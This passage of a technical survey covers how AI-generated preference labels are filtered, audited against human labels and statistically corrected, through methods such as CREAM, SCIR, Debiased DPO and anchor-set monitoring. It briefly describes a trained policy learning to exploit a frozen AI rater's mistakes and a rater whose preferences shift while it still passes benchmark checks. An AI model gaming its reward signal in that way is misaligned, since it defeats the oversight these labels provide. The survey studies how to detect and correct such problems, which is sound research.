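If two raters are each 75% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, and the labels they agree on are 90% accurate. But if the second rater guesses at random, the filter discards half the data, and the remaining labels are no more accurate than the first rater's were before filtering.

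Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, tested a filter of this kind on conversations between a customer-service agent and a simulated user. They instructed the agent to behave well, acceptably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness. In each pair of conversations, they labelled the one with the better instruction as better. Agents don't always follow such instructions, so some labels were wrong. Two small models then compared the conversations, and a pair was removed if either model rejected it.

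Three people judged each of 150 pairs. Before filtering, 73.3% of the labels matched the human majority. Among the 104 pairs that passed both models, 84.6% of the labels matched it.

The first model rejected 36 pairs, of which 22 had wrong labels. The second then rejected 2 of the 18 remaining pairs with wrong labels (11%) and 8 of the 96 with correct labels (8%), which is hardly better than rejecting pairs at random. The second model might have done well on its own, but it added little as a second check.

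When the filter rejected a pair, Chang and colleagues also generated new conversations up to twice. The share that passed fell from 68.4% on the first attempt to 45.4% on the second and 35.8% on the third. People checked only first attempts, so the accuracy of the later ones is unknown. It could be lower, because each retry gives a wrong label another chance to get past both models.

In a study of grammar correction, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 compare corrections of the same sentence. They kept only pairs on which all three models chose the same correction. Four people then judged 50 unanimous pairs and 50 rejected pairs, on which the models had split.

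| | Unanimous pairs | Split pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of the four people agreed | 31 of 50 (62.0%) | 19 of 50 (38.0%) |
| The AI label matched their verdict | 24 of 31 (77.4%) | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant ($p=0.027$), but the second row has too few pairs to rule out chance. The evidence that unanimity selects pairs that people also find clear is therefore stronger than the evidence that it selects correct labels.

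Ryu and colleagues also compared the three raters with an existing set of human judgements. Individually, the raters matched people's overall preference 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, their unanimous verdicts would have matched it about 98% of the time. The actual figure was 83.1%, so the raters were often wrong on the same pairs.

On faithfulness to the original sentence, unanimous verdicts did worse (56.1%) than Claude Haiku 4.5 alone (68.5%). Shared errors aren't needed to explain this. The other two raters scored only 39.5% and 47.0%, and the formula for independent errors, extended to three raters, predicts 56%. Adding a rater that does worse than guessing makes a unanimity filter worse. (These human judgements seem to cover overall quality only, so the raters may have judged faithfulness better than the scores suggest. When the four people judged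 faithfulness directly, they agreed with 21 of 25 labels.)

### Comparing successive versions of a model

In self-rewarding, there is no other rater to ask. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, used the previous round's model instead. Their method measures how far the two versions agree:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. It ranks them by its implicit reward, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model.
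3. The previous round's model ranks the same answers in the same way.
4. Five answers form ten pairs. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, averaged over all prompts, is the consistency rate $C$.

The current model's top and bottom answers become the training pair, $y^+$ and $y^-$. With $L$ for the DPO loss on a pair whose first answer is the preferred one, the model trains on

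$$C\,L(y^+,y^-)+(1-C)\,L(y^-,y^+)$$

This loss is lowest when the model prefers $y^+$ with probability $C$, so a rate of 0.9 turns every label into a 90% soft label. The method drops no pairs, and it can't treat doubtful pairs differently from clear ones because every pair in a round gets the same rate.

The table shows Llama 3's average accuracy on five benchmarks of science questions, social reasoning and school maths. Both methods rated answers by implicit reward, but plain self-rewarding gave its labels full weight.

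| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

With a fixed rate chosen by hand instead of the measured one, the score after two rounds was 81.3%, so softening the labels by a constant amount gave only part of the gain. Llama 2, a weaker model, started at 49.4%. After two rounds, its score was 40.1% with plain self-rewarding and 50.5% with CREAM. An outside reward model, helped by the benchmarks' own answers, raised the score to 59.4%. The consistency rate therefore prevented the decline but did little to make up for Llama 2's weakness as a rater.

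It is less clear why the method works. In the first round, $C$ averaged 0.39, so the loss gave the reversed labels more weight than the model's own. The figure was low partly because of how it was measured. The researchers had no earlier implicit reward to compare with, so they ranked the answers by their probability under $\pi_0$, which the current model's reward subtracts. The two rankings would therefore tend to disagree whatever the quality of the labels. The small gain in that round may have come from giving all the labels less weight, since the rate barely distinguished good labels from bad.

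In the second round, $C$ was 0.92, so the labels had nearly full weight. A high $C$ shows that the rankings are stable, but they may still be wrong. For example, a model that always ranks longer answers higher would score 1. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the previous model with an outside reward model in the first round, which raised Llama 2's average from 48.8% to 50.2% but hardly changed Llama 3's.

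### Comparing a model's verdict with its implicit reward

A DPO-trained model's judgment of which of two answers is better can conflict with its implicit rewards for them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that under plain self-rewarding, Mistral 7B's judgments and implicit rewards conflicted on about half of all pairs in each of three rounds, which is about as often as they would by chance.

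Their method, called SCIR, trains on a pair only when the two ratings agree:

$$\mathbb{1}[r_1=r_2]\;L_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the verdict $r_1$ and the implicit reward $r_2$ favour the same answer, and 0 otherwise. The verdict is an average over both answer orders and two wordings of the question. The model repeats the comparison at every training step, so the labels stay current as it changes. The second term trains the two ratings to agree by pulling one towards the other when the other's confidence is above 70%.

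Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. With plain self-rewarding, it started and ended at 10.7%, and with an outside reward model it rose to 15.9%. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the last round without the filter, and the win rate rose from 18.5% to only 22.4%, so the filter accounted for about 2.5 of the 6.4 points gained in that round. When they removed the consistency training instead, the win rate reached 22.7%.

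The two parts of the method conflict. Agreement is informative when two ratings could easily have differed, but the second term makes them differ less, whether or not they are right. A confident mistake in one rating can therefore spread to the other and pass the filter. This doesn't seem to have happened within three rounds, at least for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. On RewardBench, the labels on which its two ratings agreed became more accurate from round to round with SCIR and less accurate with plain self-rewarding.

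### Setting a confidence threshold with human labels

The filters described so far use no human labels, so the developer can't use them to measure how accurate the surviving labels are. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), by Jung, Brahman and Choi, uses a single model's confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to pass to people. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, it sets the confidence threshold on a calibration set to guarantee a level of agreement with people.

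Suppose, for example, that a developer wants accepted labels to match people's at least 90% of the time, and 100 human-labelled pairs lie above a proposed threshold. If the AI labels disagree with people on four of them, the threshold is acceptable at 95% confidence, because a true disagreement rate of 10% would produce four or fewer only about 2% of the time. Five disagreements would be too many, since the same true rate would produce five or fewer about 6% of the time. A developer who tries many thresholds must adjust the test for the number tried, or one may pass by luck.

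This kind of guarantee covers only pairs like those in the calibration set, and training changes what the policy writes. It also limits how many errors remain but not their direction, so a threshold can satisfy it even if every error in the permitted 10% favours longer answers.

The filter also depends on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Rao and Callison-Burch measured this for Jev, another typed decision model, on seven datasets with graded criteria. On six of them, a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 57 to 70% of the time. On the seventh, a set of learner essays, the figure was 49%, no better than chance.

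They also simulated cascades, in which a decision model handles the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a stronger language model. These often cut costs by more than half. But no cascade that started with Jev and fell back on a low-priced language model beat the best single rater by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight.

### Raters that are wrong together

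Several raters are worth less than their number suggests if they tend to err on the same items. Suppose $k$ votes each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is $\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big)$. For $n$ independent votes it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

$$n=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so

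$$n=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18$$

Five such raters would be worth 1.95 votes, and no number of them could be worth more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of all items. Unanimous answers were therefore more reliable, but 9.1% of them were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the models had erred independently.

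Some of these errors are debatable because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where raters choose between two answers as they would for preference labels, the models were worth 1.99 votes. The best single model there was correct 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the majority vote. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and raising the sampling temperature made almost no difference on the sentence pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the models' worth from 2.18 votes to 1.94.

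Choosing raters from different companies only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. A panel of raters chosen for accuracy will therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

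Kohli similarly found that errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Preference labels are simpler than multiple choice because there is only one wrong answer, so two raters that err on the same pair of responses always agree.

Confidence doesn't reveal these shared errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's 84 most confident mistakes with three language models' answers on the same items. In 96.0% of cases the language model gave the same wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Most of Jev's confident mistakes were on items where the human raters disagreed, so some may be matters of opinion. But a developer who used the language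 models to check Jev's confident labels would have approved nearly all of these mistakes.

### How unanimity can concentrate a bias

In an invented example, three raters are each right on 75% of pairs. A shared bias misleads all three on the same 10% of pairs, and their other errors are independent. Each rater must then be right on five-sixths of the remaining 90%, because $0.9\times\frac56=0.75$.

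All three are right on $0.9\times(5/6)^3=52.1\%$ of pairs, and all three make an independent error on $0.9\times(1/6)^3=0.4\%$. The bias misleads all three on another 10%, so requiring unanimity keeps 62.5% of pairs, and $52.1/62.5=83\%$ of the kept labels are right.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Correct labels | Independent errors | Errors from the shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 100% | 75% | 15% | 10% |
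| Majority of three | 100% | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| All three agree | 62.5% | 83% | 1% | 16% |
| All nine agree | 27% | 64% | 0% | 36% |

The last three columns are shares of the kept labels. The filter never removes a pair on which the bias misleads every rater, so the share of biased labels grows from 10% to $10/62.5=16\%$ as the dataset shrinks.

With three raters, majority vote is as accurate as unanimity and keeps every pair. Its remaining errors are also less harmful, because more of them are independent and average out in training. With nine raters, unanimity does worse than a single rater. Kohli's nine models did much better than this, so their shared errors can't have been as uniform as the example assumes. The example still shows that a stricter filter isn't always better, and that accuracy alone may not reveal a change in the type of error.

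### Which errors each check can catch

| Check | Can remove | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer orders | Position bias | Preferences for any feature of the answers |
| Repeated questions | Verdicts that vary by chance | Any stable bias |
| Several raters | Random errors and biases peculiar to one rater | Biases the raters share |
| Successive versions | Rankings that changed in the last round | Biases that both versions have |
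| Verdict and implicit reward | Errors in only one of them | Preferences that appear in both |
| Threshold set on human labels | Low-confidence labels, until agreement with people is high enough | One-sided errors within the permitted rate, and biases of the people |

Every check that drops pairs also removes some correct labels. The filters in *PADMÉ* removed 24 of 40 wrong labels and 22 of 110 correct ones. In Kohli's experiment, requiring unanimity would discard 681 items, including about 430 that the majority vote labeled correctly.

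The value of those labels depends on whether their errors are random. If they are, each label with error rate $e$ would be worth about $(1-2e)^2$ clean ones, by the earlier calculation for flipped labels. If Kohli's items are treated as two-way comparisons, the 319 unanimous labels would be worth about 213 clean labels and the full 1,000, weighted equally, about 194, so the filter would help slightly. Keeping the other 681 at a lower weight would add about 47 to the 213, which is an argument for softening doubtful labels instead of dropping them.

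Dropping close pairs can also strengthen a bias while making the labels more accurate. Suppose one answer in each pair has some feature, such as a list, and its true quality advantage is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so people prefer it half the time. A rater that makes no random errors but overrates this answer by 0.4 picks it in 70% of pairs and is right in 80%.

Now the developer keeps only pairs that the rater scores at least 0.4 apart, which corresponds to about 60% confidence. When the answer with the feature is better, the bias widens the gap, so all of those pairs pass the filter. When it is worse, the bias narrows or reverses the gap, and only one pair in five passes. The filter keeps 60% of the data, and every remaining label is correct. But the answer with the feature is preferred in 83% of the remaining pairs, up from 70% before filtering. As in *Alignment Tampering*, a policy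 can learn to overuse a feature from labels that are all correct, because the filter has removed most of the pairs in which the better answer lacked it.

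## Human audits and corrections based on them

Agreement checks leave in place any bias that the raters share, and collecting more AI labels doesn't reveal it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a common kind of correction, which treats a rater's score as the answer's quality plus a bonus $c$ for a feature such as length, and tries to estimate $c$ from the verdicts. Raising the quality of every long answer by 0.3 and lowering $c$ by 0.3 changes no verdict's probability, so both versions fit the data equally well. In tests with four real raters, making 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$. (Position bias is an exception, because a developer can show the same two answers in both orders.)

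A correction without human labels therefore depends on an assumption, usually that length is unrelated to quality. That assumption fails on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, where longer summaries tended to be better. Correcting for length there lowered the share of the best summaries the method found from 52% to 43%. Xu and colleagues instead used human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting, which raised a rater's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86% on a part of LLMBar where the worse answers are deliberately attractive.

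A developer can use a few trusted labels to help decide whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues apply one only if the corrected scores agree with those labels at least as often as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted pairs, this rule accepted no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of accepting them could be as high as 6%. Even with 40 trusted pairs, the rule accepted a useful correction only 59% of the time.

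### Designing an audit

An audit compares AI labels with human labels on a random sample of pairs. The human labelers shouldn't see the AI labels, which could sway their choices and inflate the agreement rate. The developer should also keep the sample out of training and out of any decision about which rater, prompt or filter to use. A reward model tends to match the labels it was trained on, and a rater chosen because it did best on 300 pairs probably did so partly by luck.

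The size of the sample depends on the precision the developer needs. For a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence and an agreement rate $p$, the number of pairs is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{m^2}$$

At 75% agreement, a margin of 5 points takes about 290 pairs, whether the full dataset has ten thousand labels or ten million. At one to ten dollars per label, in line with Lambert's estimates, such an audit costs roughly $300 to $3,000. (For numerical scores, *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* derives a bound on the number of human annotations from a different measure of agreement, the intraclass correlation coefficient.)

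The developer should then split the results by the difference in length between the answers, by style and by the model that wrote them, because a rater can be accurate overall but poor on one kind of pair. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction in which the rater's error rates can differ between parts of the data. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. Monitoring the pooled results never raised an alarm at any of three sampling rates, but monitoring each topic separately did.

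Splitting the sample into groups makes the estimate for each group less precise. With 290 pairs split into four equal groups, each group has about 72 pairs and a margin of error of 10 percentage points. A developer who wants a margin of 5 points in every group needs about 1,150 pairs in total.

Each round of training also needs a fresh sample of answers from the current policy, because the rater may judge them less accurately than the old ones. In the live-scoring experiments, agreement on a fixed test set did not predict what happened when a policy trained against the rater. Public benchmarks cannot replace this sample either. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a rater can pass a benchmark check while its preferences shift systematically on other data.

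People's choices can be unstable, so a second person should judge some of the pairs. If two people agree on only 75% of them, a rater that agrees with people 75% of the time may be doing about as well as anyone could.

### How a high agreement rate can hide a bias

An agreement rate counts disagreements but ignores their direction. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which only the AI picks the longer answer, and $h$ the share on which only the person does. Then

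$$\text{agreement}=1-(a+h),\qquad \text{length bias}=a-h$$

At 75% agreement, $a$ and $h$ add up to 25%. The rater picks the longer answer exactly as often as people do if $a$ and $h$ are equal, and 25 percentage points more often if $h$ is zero.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an AI rater that agrees with people at a rate of $r$ can have a bias of up to $1-r$ in either direction, unless people's choices are very lopsided. Comparisons between models are even less safe, because the bias can favour one model and count against the other. On MT-Bench, where AI raters agree with experts about 85% of the time, the ranking of two models is guaranteed to be right only if their true win rates differ by more than 30 percentage points.

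To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI rater picks the longer answer in 68% of 10,000 pairs. The developer also has people judge 300 pairs, with these results:

| | People pick the longer answer | People pick the shorter answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI picks the longer answer | 48% | 20% | 68% |
| AI picks the shorter answer | 7% | 25% | 32% |
| Total | 55% | 45% | 100% |

The AI rater agreed with people on 73% of the pairs, but it picked the longer answer more often than they did. On 60 pairs only the AI picked the longer answer, and on 21 only the person did. This is a length bias of 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

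### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

Suppose the developer now wants to estimate how often people would pick the longer answer across all the data. Prediction-powered inference takes the percentage of the large set in which the AI picked the longer answer and subtracts the bias measured in the audit. Here that gives 68% minus 13 percentage points, or 55%.

To find the precision of this estimate, let $z$ be 1 when people pick the longer answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat z$ be the same for the AI. With $N$ AI-labelled pairs and $n$ audited ones, the variance is

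$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat z-z)}{n}=\frac{0.218}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.253}{300}$$

The standard error is the square root of this, 2.9 points. The 300 human labels alone also give an estimate of 55%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2475/300}$, or 2.9 points, so adding the 10,000 AI labels did not improve the estimate.

This is because of the second term. The variance of $\hat z-z$ is the disagreement rate minus the squared bias, $0.27-0.13^2=0.253$. The human labels have a variance of 0.2475, so the correction introduces as much uncertainty as it was meant to avoid. When people are split about evenly, the simple correction helps only if the rater disagrees with them on fewer than about a quarter of the pairs.

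A weighted version does better. It starts from the human share and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the AI's share on the large set and its share on the audited pairs. If the audit happened to include too many pairs on which the AI picks the longer answer, this partly makes up for the bad luck. The best fraction is

$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,\hat z)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)}=\frac{0.106}{1.03\times0.218}\approx0.47$$

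With this weight, the standard error falls to 2.6 points. Reaching that precision without AI labels would take about 375 human labels, so the 10,000 AI labels add as much precision as about 75 more human labels would.

### The most that AI labels can save

More labels from the same rater would hardly help. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels and a random audit, no unbiased method is more precise than the weighted one. They also show that it can stretch the human labels by a factor of at most

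$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the AI's labels and people's. In the invented audit, $\rho$ is 0.46, so even unlimited AI labels would make 300 human labels worth only about 380.

Their main result is that when a rater is no more capable than the model it judges, AI labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The result assumes that each of the model's answers is either right or wrong, and that the rater's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Under these assumptions, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half, which gives the limit. A high agreement rate doesn't help here. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time, a rater that approves every answer is also right 95% of the time, but its approvals carry no information about which answers are wrong.

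This theorem does not apply to the invented audit, because the rater's 73% agreement is higher than the 55% share the developer wants to estimate. The saving in that audit is small because the correlation is weak.

In tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, yes-or-no verdicts could reduce the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit is higher when the rater makes fewer mistakes than the model it judges. If the rater makes half as many, the weighted method could reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to four. Raters are most likely to have this advantage on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

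These results are about estimating an average, such as a win rate. They don't show how many human labels it takes to train a good policy. A developer who knows that a rater has a 13-point length bias still doesn't know which of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

### Correcting the training loss

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* applies the same idea to training. Its method, Debiased DPO, corrects the loss as a whole, so the developer doesn't have to find the wrong labels. Write $\ell_i(z)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on pair $i$ when the label is $z$. The method minimises

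$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\hat z_j)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

The first sum is the usual loss on the $N$ AI-labelled pairs. The second runs over the $n$ pairs that have both an AI label $\hat z_i$ and a human label $z_i$, and estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. The bracket is zero if the two labels agree; otherwise, the method subtracts the loss for the AI label and adds the loss for the human one.

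On average, this gives the same loss as human labels on every pair would. The earlier correction for random flips raised a biased 60% preference for longer answers to 67%, although people had no preference. Debiased DPO would bring it back to 50%, because the human labels show the direction of the errors as well as their number.

The weight $w_i$ matters when different models wrote the answers in the two sets. If $\pi_A$ wrote the AI-labelled answers and $\pi_H$ the human-labelled ones, the weight is

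$$w_i=\frac{\pi_A(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_H(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_A(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_H(y_2\mid x)}$$

so pairs that the first model is more likely to write count for more. These ratios can become extreme with long answers. If two answers have 400 tokens between them and $\pi_A$ makes each token just 1% more likely than $\pi_H$ does, the pair gets a weight of about 53, and a few such pairs can dominate the correction. Auditing a random sample of the pairs that the AI labelled avoids the problem, because every weight is then 1.

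The paper proves a bound on how far the trained policy's reward falls short of the best possible, under four assumptions:

- Some policy in the class that training can reach has the true reward as its implicit reward, and rewards are bounded.
- The reference model's probability for any answer, and every weight, is at least some $\epsilon>0$.
- The class of policies has limited complexity $v$.
- The AI and people disagree at a rate of about $\nu$.

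The shortfall is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\right]$$

where the last factor is the error in estimating the weights. More AI labels shrink only the first term. The second shrinks with more human labels or a rater that disagrees with people less often. The bound is useful for seeing what matters, but not for choosing a sample size, because a language model gives any particular long answer a minute probability, which makes $1/\epsilon$ enormous.

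The requirement that rewards be bounded is also stronger than it seems. When the labels on a pair disagree, the correction keeps lowering the loss at a constant rate as the policy moves towards the human choice. A large model that memorises the audited pairs could therefore lower the total loss without limit, whereas the ordinary DPO loss can't fall below zero. Developers using the method probably need short training runs or a separate check for overfitting.

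### What Debiased DPO achieved in tests

In the three main experiments, the researchers took labelled pairs, flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the true label for a fifth of the pairs. They compared Debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the resulting mixture and with ordinary DPO trained on all the true labels. The models were small, with 125 million parameters for film reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. For a fourth experiment, they replaced the random flips with labels from a weak AI rater, Qwen3-1.7B, and used a much larger Qwen3 model in place of people.

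The table shows win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks, sampled with little randomness.

| Task | Starting model | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
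| Dialogue, weak AI rater | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the first three rows, Debiased DPO closed 77 to 92% of the gap between mixed and true labels. This doesn't show that it removes a systematic bias, because the flips were random. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, training on the true fifth alone. By the earlier calculation, a label with a 40% chance of being flipped is worth about 4% of a clean one. The remaining four fifths of the data were therefore worth about 3% of a clean dataset, compared with 20% for the true labels. Much of the gain may have come from giving those true labels more influence.

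The paper reports a similar result for a second method, which estimates preference probabilities directly. That method's win rate on summaries rose from 71.7% to 77.6% when the researchers gave the human labels extra weight.

The last row is the more realistic test because the weak rater's errors presumably followed some pattern. That rater agreed with the stronger model on 62.4% of pairs, and Debiased DPO closed 60% of the gap in this test. The stronger model also judged the final answers, so the result shows that the method recovered that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

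### Choosing which labels people check

A developer who mainly wants to repair labels may prefer to have people check the doubtful ones instead of a random sample. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each AI label matches the human choice. Their method uses the checked pairs as evidence about similar unchecked ones, asks people about pairs that remain uncertain, and repeats. Finally, it reverses the labels it predicts are wrong.

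On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, GPT-5.4's labels matched people's 63.9% of the time. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human checks. Four standard methods, including logistic regression and random forests, made the labels worse, reaching 59.5 to 63.2% with 590 checks each. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker rater, AURA raised accuracy from 53.7% to 77.7% on average with about 279 checks, though results varied by almost 10 points between runs.

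Choosing which pairs to check contributed little to these gains. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 66.9% with chosen pairs and to 66.4% with random ones. Spreading the evidence mattered far more. When Zhang and colleagues switched that step off, the method reversed more than 2,000 labels, many of them correct, and accuracy fell to 53.4%.

Checking only uncertain pairs can also miss a bias that the rater applies with confidence. The checked pairs don't give a fair estimate of the overall agreement rate unless the developer knows how likely each pair was to be chosen and corrects for it.

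### Stopping an audit early

Knowing each item's chance of human review can also let a developer stop an audit as soon as the result is precise enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives every item a known, nonzero chance of review. An item with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times if it is chosen. This keeps the estimate unbiased however poor the AI raters are.

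Ordinary confidence intervals allow for only one look at the data. A developer who recalculates after every label and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. Gao and colleagues avoid this by placing an imaginary stake against each possible value of the average and updating it as labels arrive. The stake against the true value doesn't grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to become large. The method rules out a value once the stake against it has grown 20-fold, which keeps the chance of ever ruling out the true value to at most 5%, however often the developer looks.

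On data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. However, being able to stop at any time requires more labels. By the earlier formula, a simple random sample gives an interval of that width with at most 385 labels if the developer fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the results only once. The simple sample is therefore the better choice for a single audit of a finished dataset, while the early-stopping method is more useful when labels keep arriving and someone is watching the results.

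Gao and colleagues also compared ways to choose items for people to label in a simulation with three AI raters. Choosing the items on which the raters disagreed most did markedly worse than choosing at random, and choosing those on which the raters were least certain did about the same as random choice. The researchers' own rule, which learns where human labels are hardest to predict, needed 10.4% fewer labels than random choice. When items are chosen by disagreement, people rarely check those on which the raters share a mistake. When they do check one, the result carries a large weight and makes the estimate less stable.

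### Telling a changed rater from a changed policy

If a new audit shows lower agreement than the previous one, the rater may have changed, for instance because a company updated the model behind its service. Or the policy may have started writing answers that the same rater judges less well. A developer can separate these causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled answers that the current rater scores again at regular intervals. Because the answers and human labels stay the same, any shift in the scores beyond chance comes from a change in the rater.

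Li tested anchor sets on the related problem of monitoring a product, where scores could fall because the answers got worse or because the rater got stricter. The method has one alarm for the scores of new answers and another for the scores of the anchors, both using bets like those of Gao and colleagues. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the alarm for new answers, the method reports that the rater has changed.

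When Li replaced the rater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly reported a changed rater in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also lowered the scores of new answers and could set off the main alarm first. The method was right in 110 of 120 runs when it waited up to 300 answers for the anchors, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. Repeating a standard statistical test on the most recent scores, which is common practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

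If the rater and the product change at about the same time, this rule flags only the change in the rater, so a real fall in quality can go unnoticed until the developer has fixed the rater and checked again. Anchors also can't replace the audit. They measure change since monitoring began, so they don't detect a bias the rater had from the start, such as favouring long answers. And a frozen rater gives the anchors the same scores even when the policy has learned to exploit the rater's mistakes. That exploitation would show up only in a fresh sample of the policy's answers.

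In self-rewarding, the rater changes every round by design. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, each later rater gave higher scores to the same answers. Human scores for those answers would have shown whether the later raters had moved closer to human judgement or further from it.
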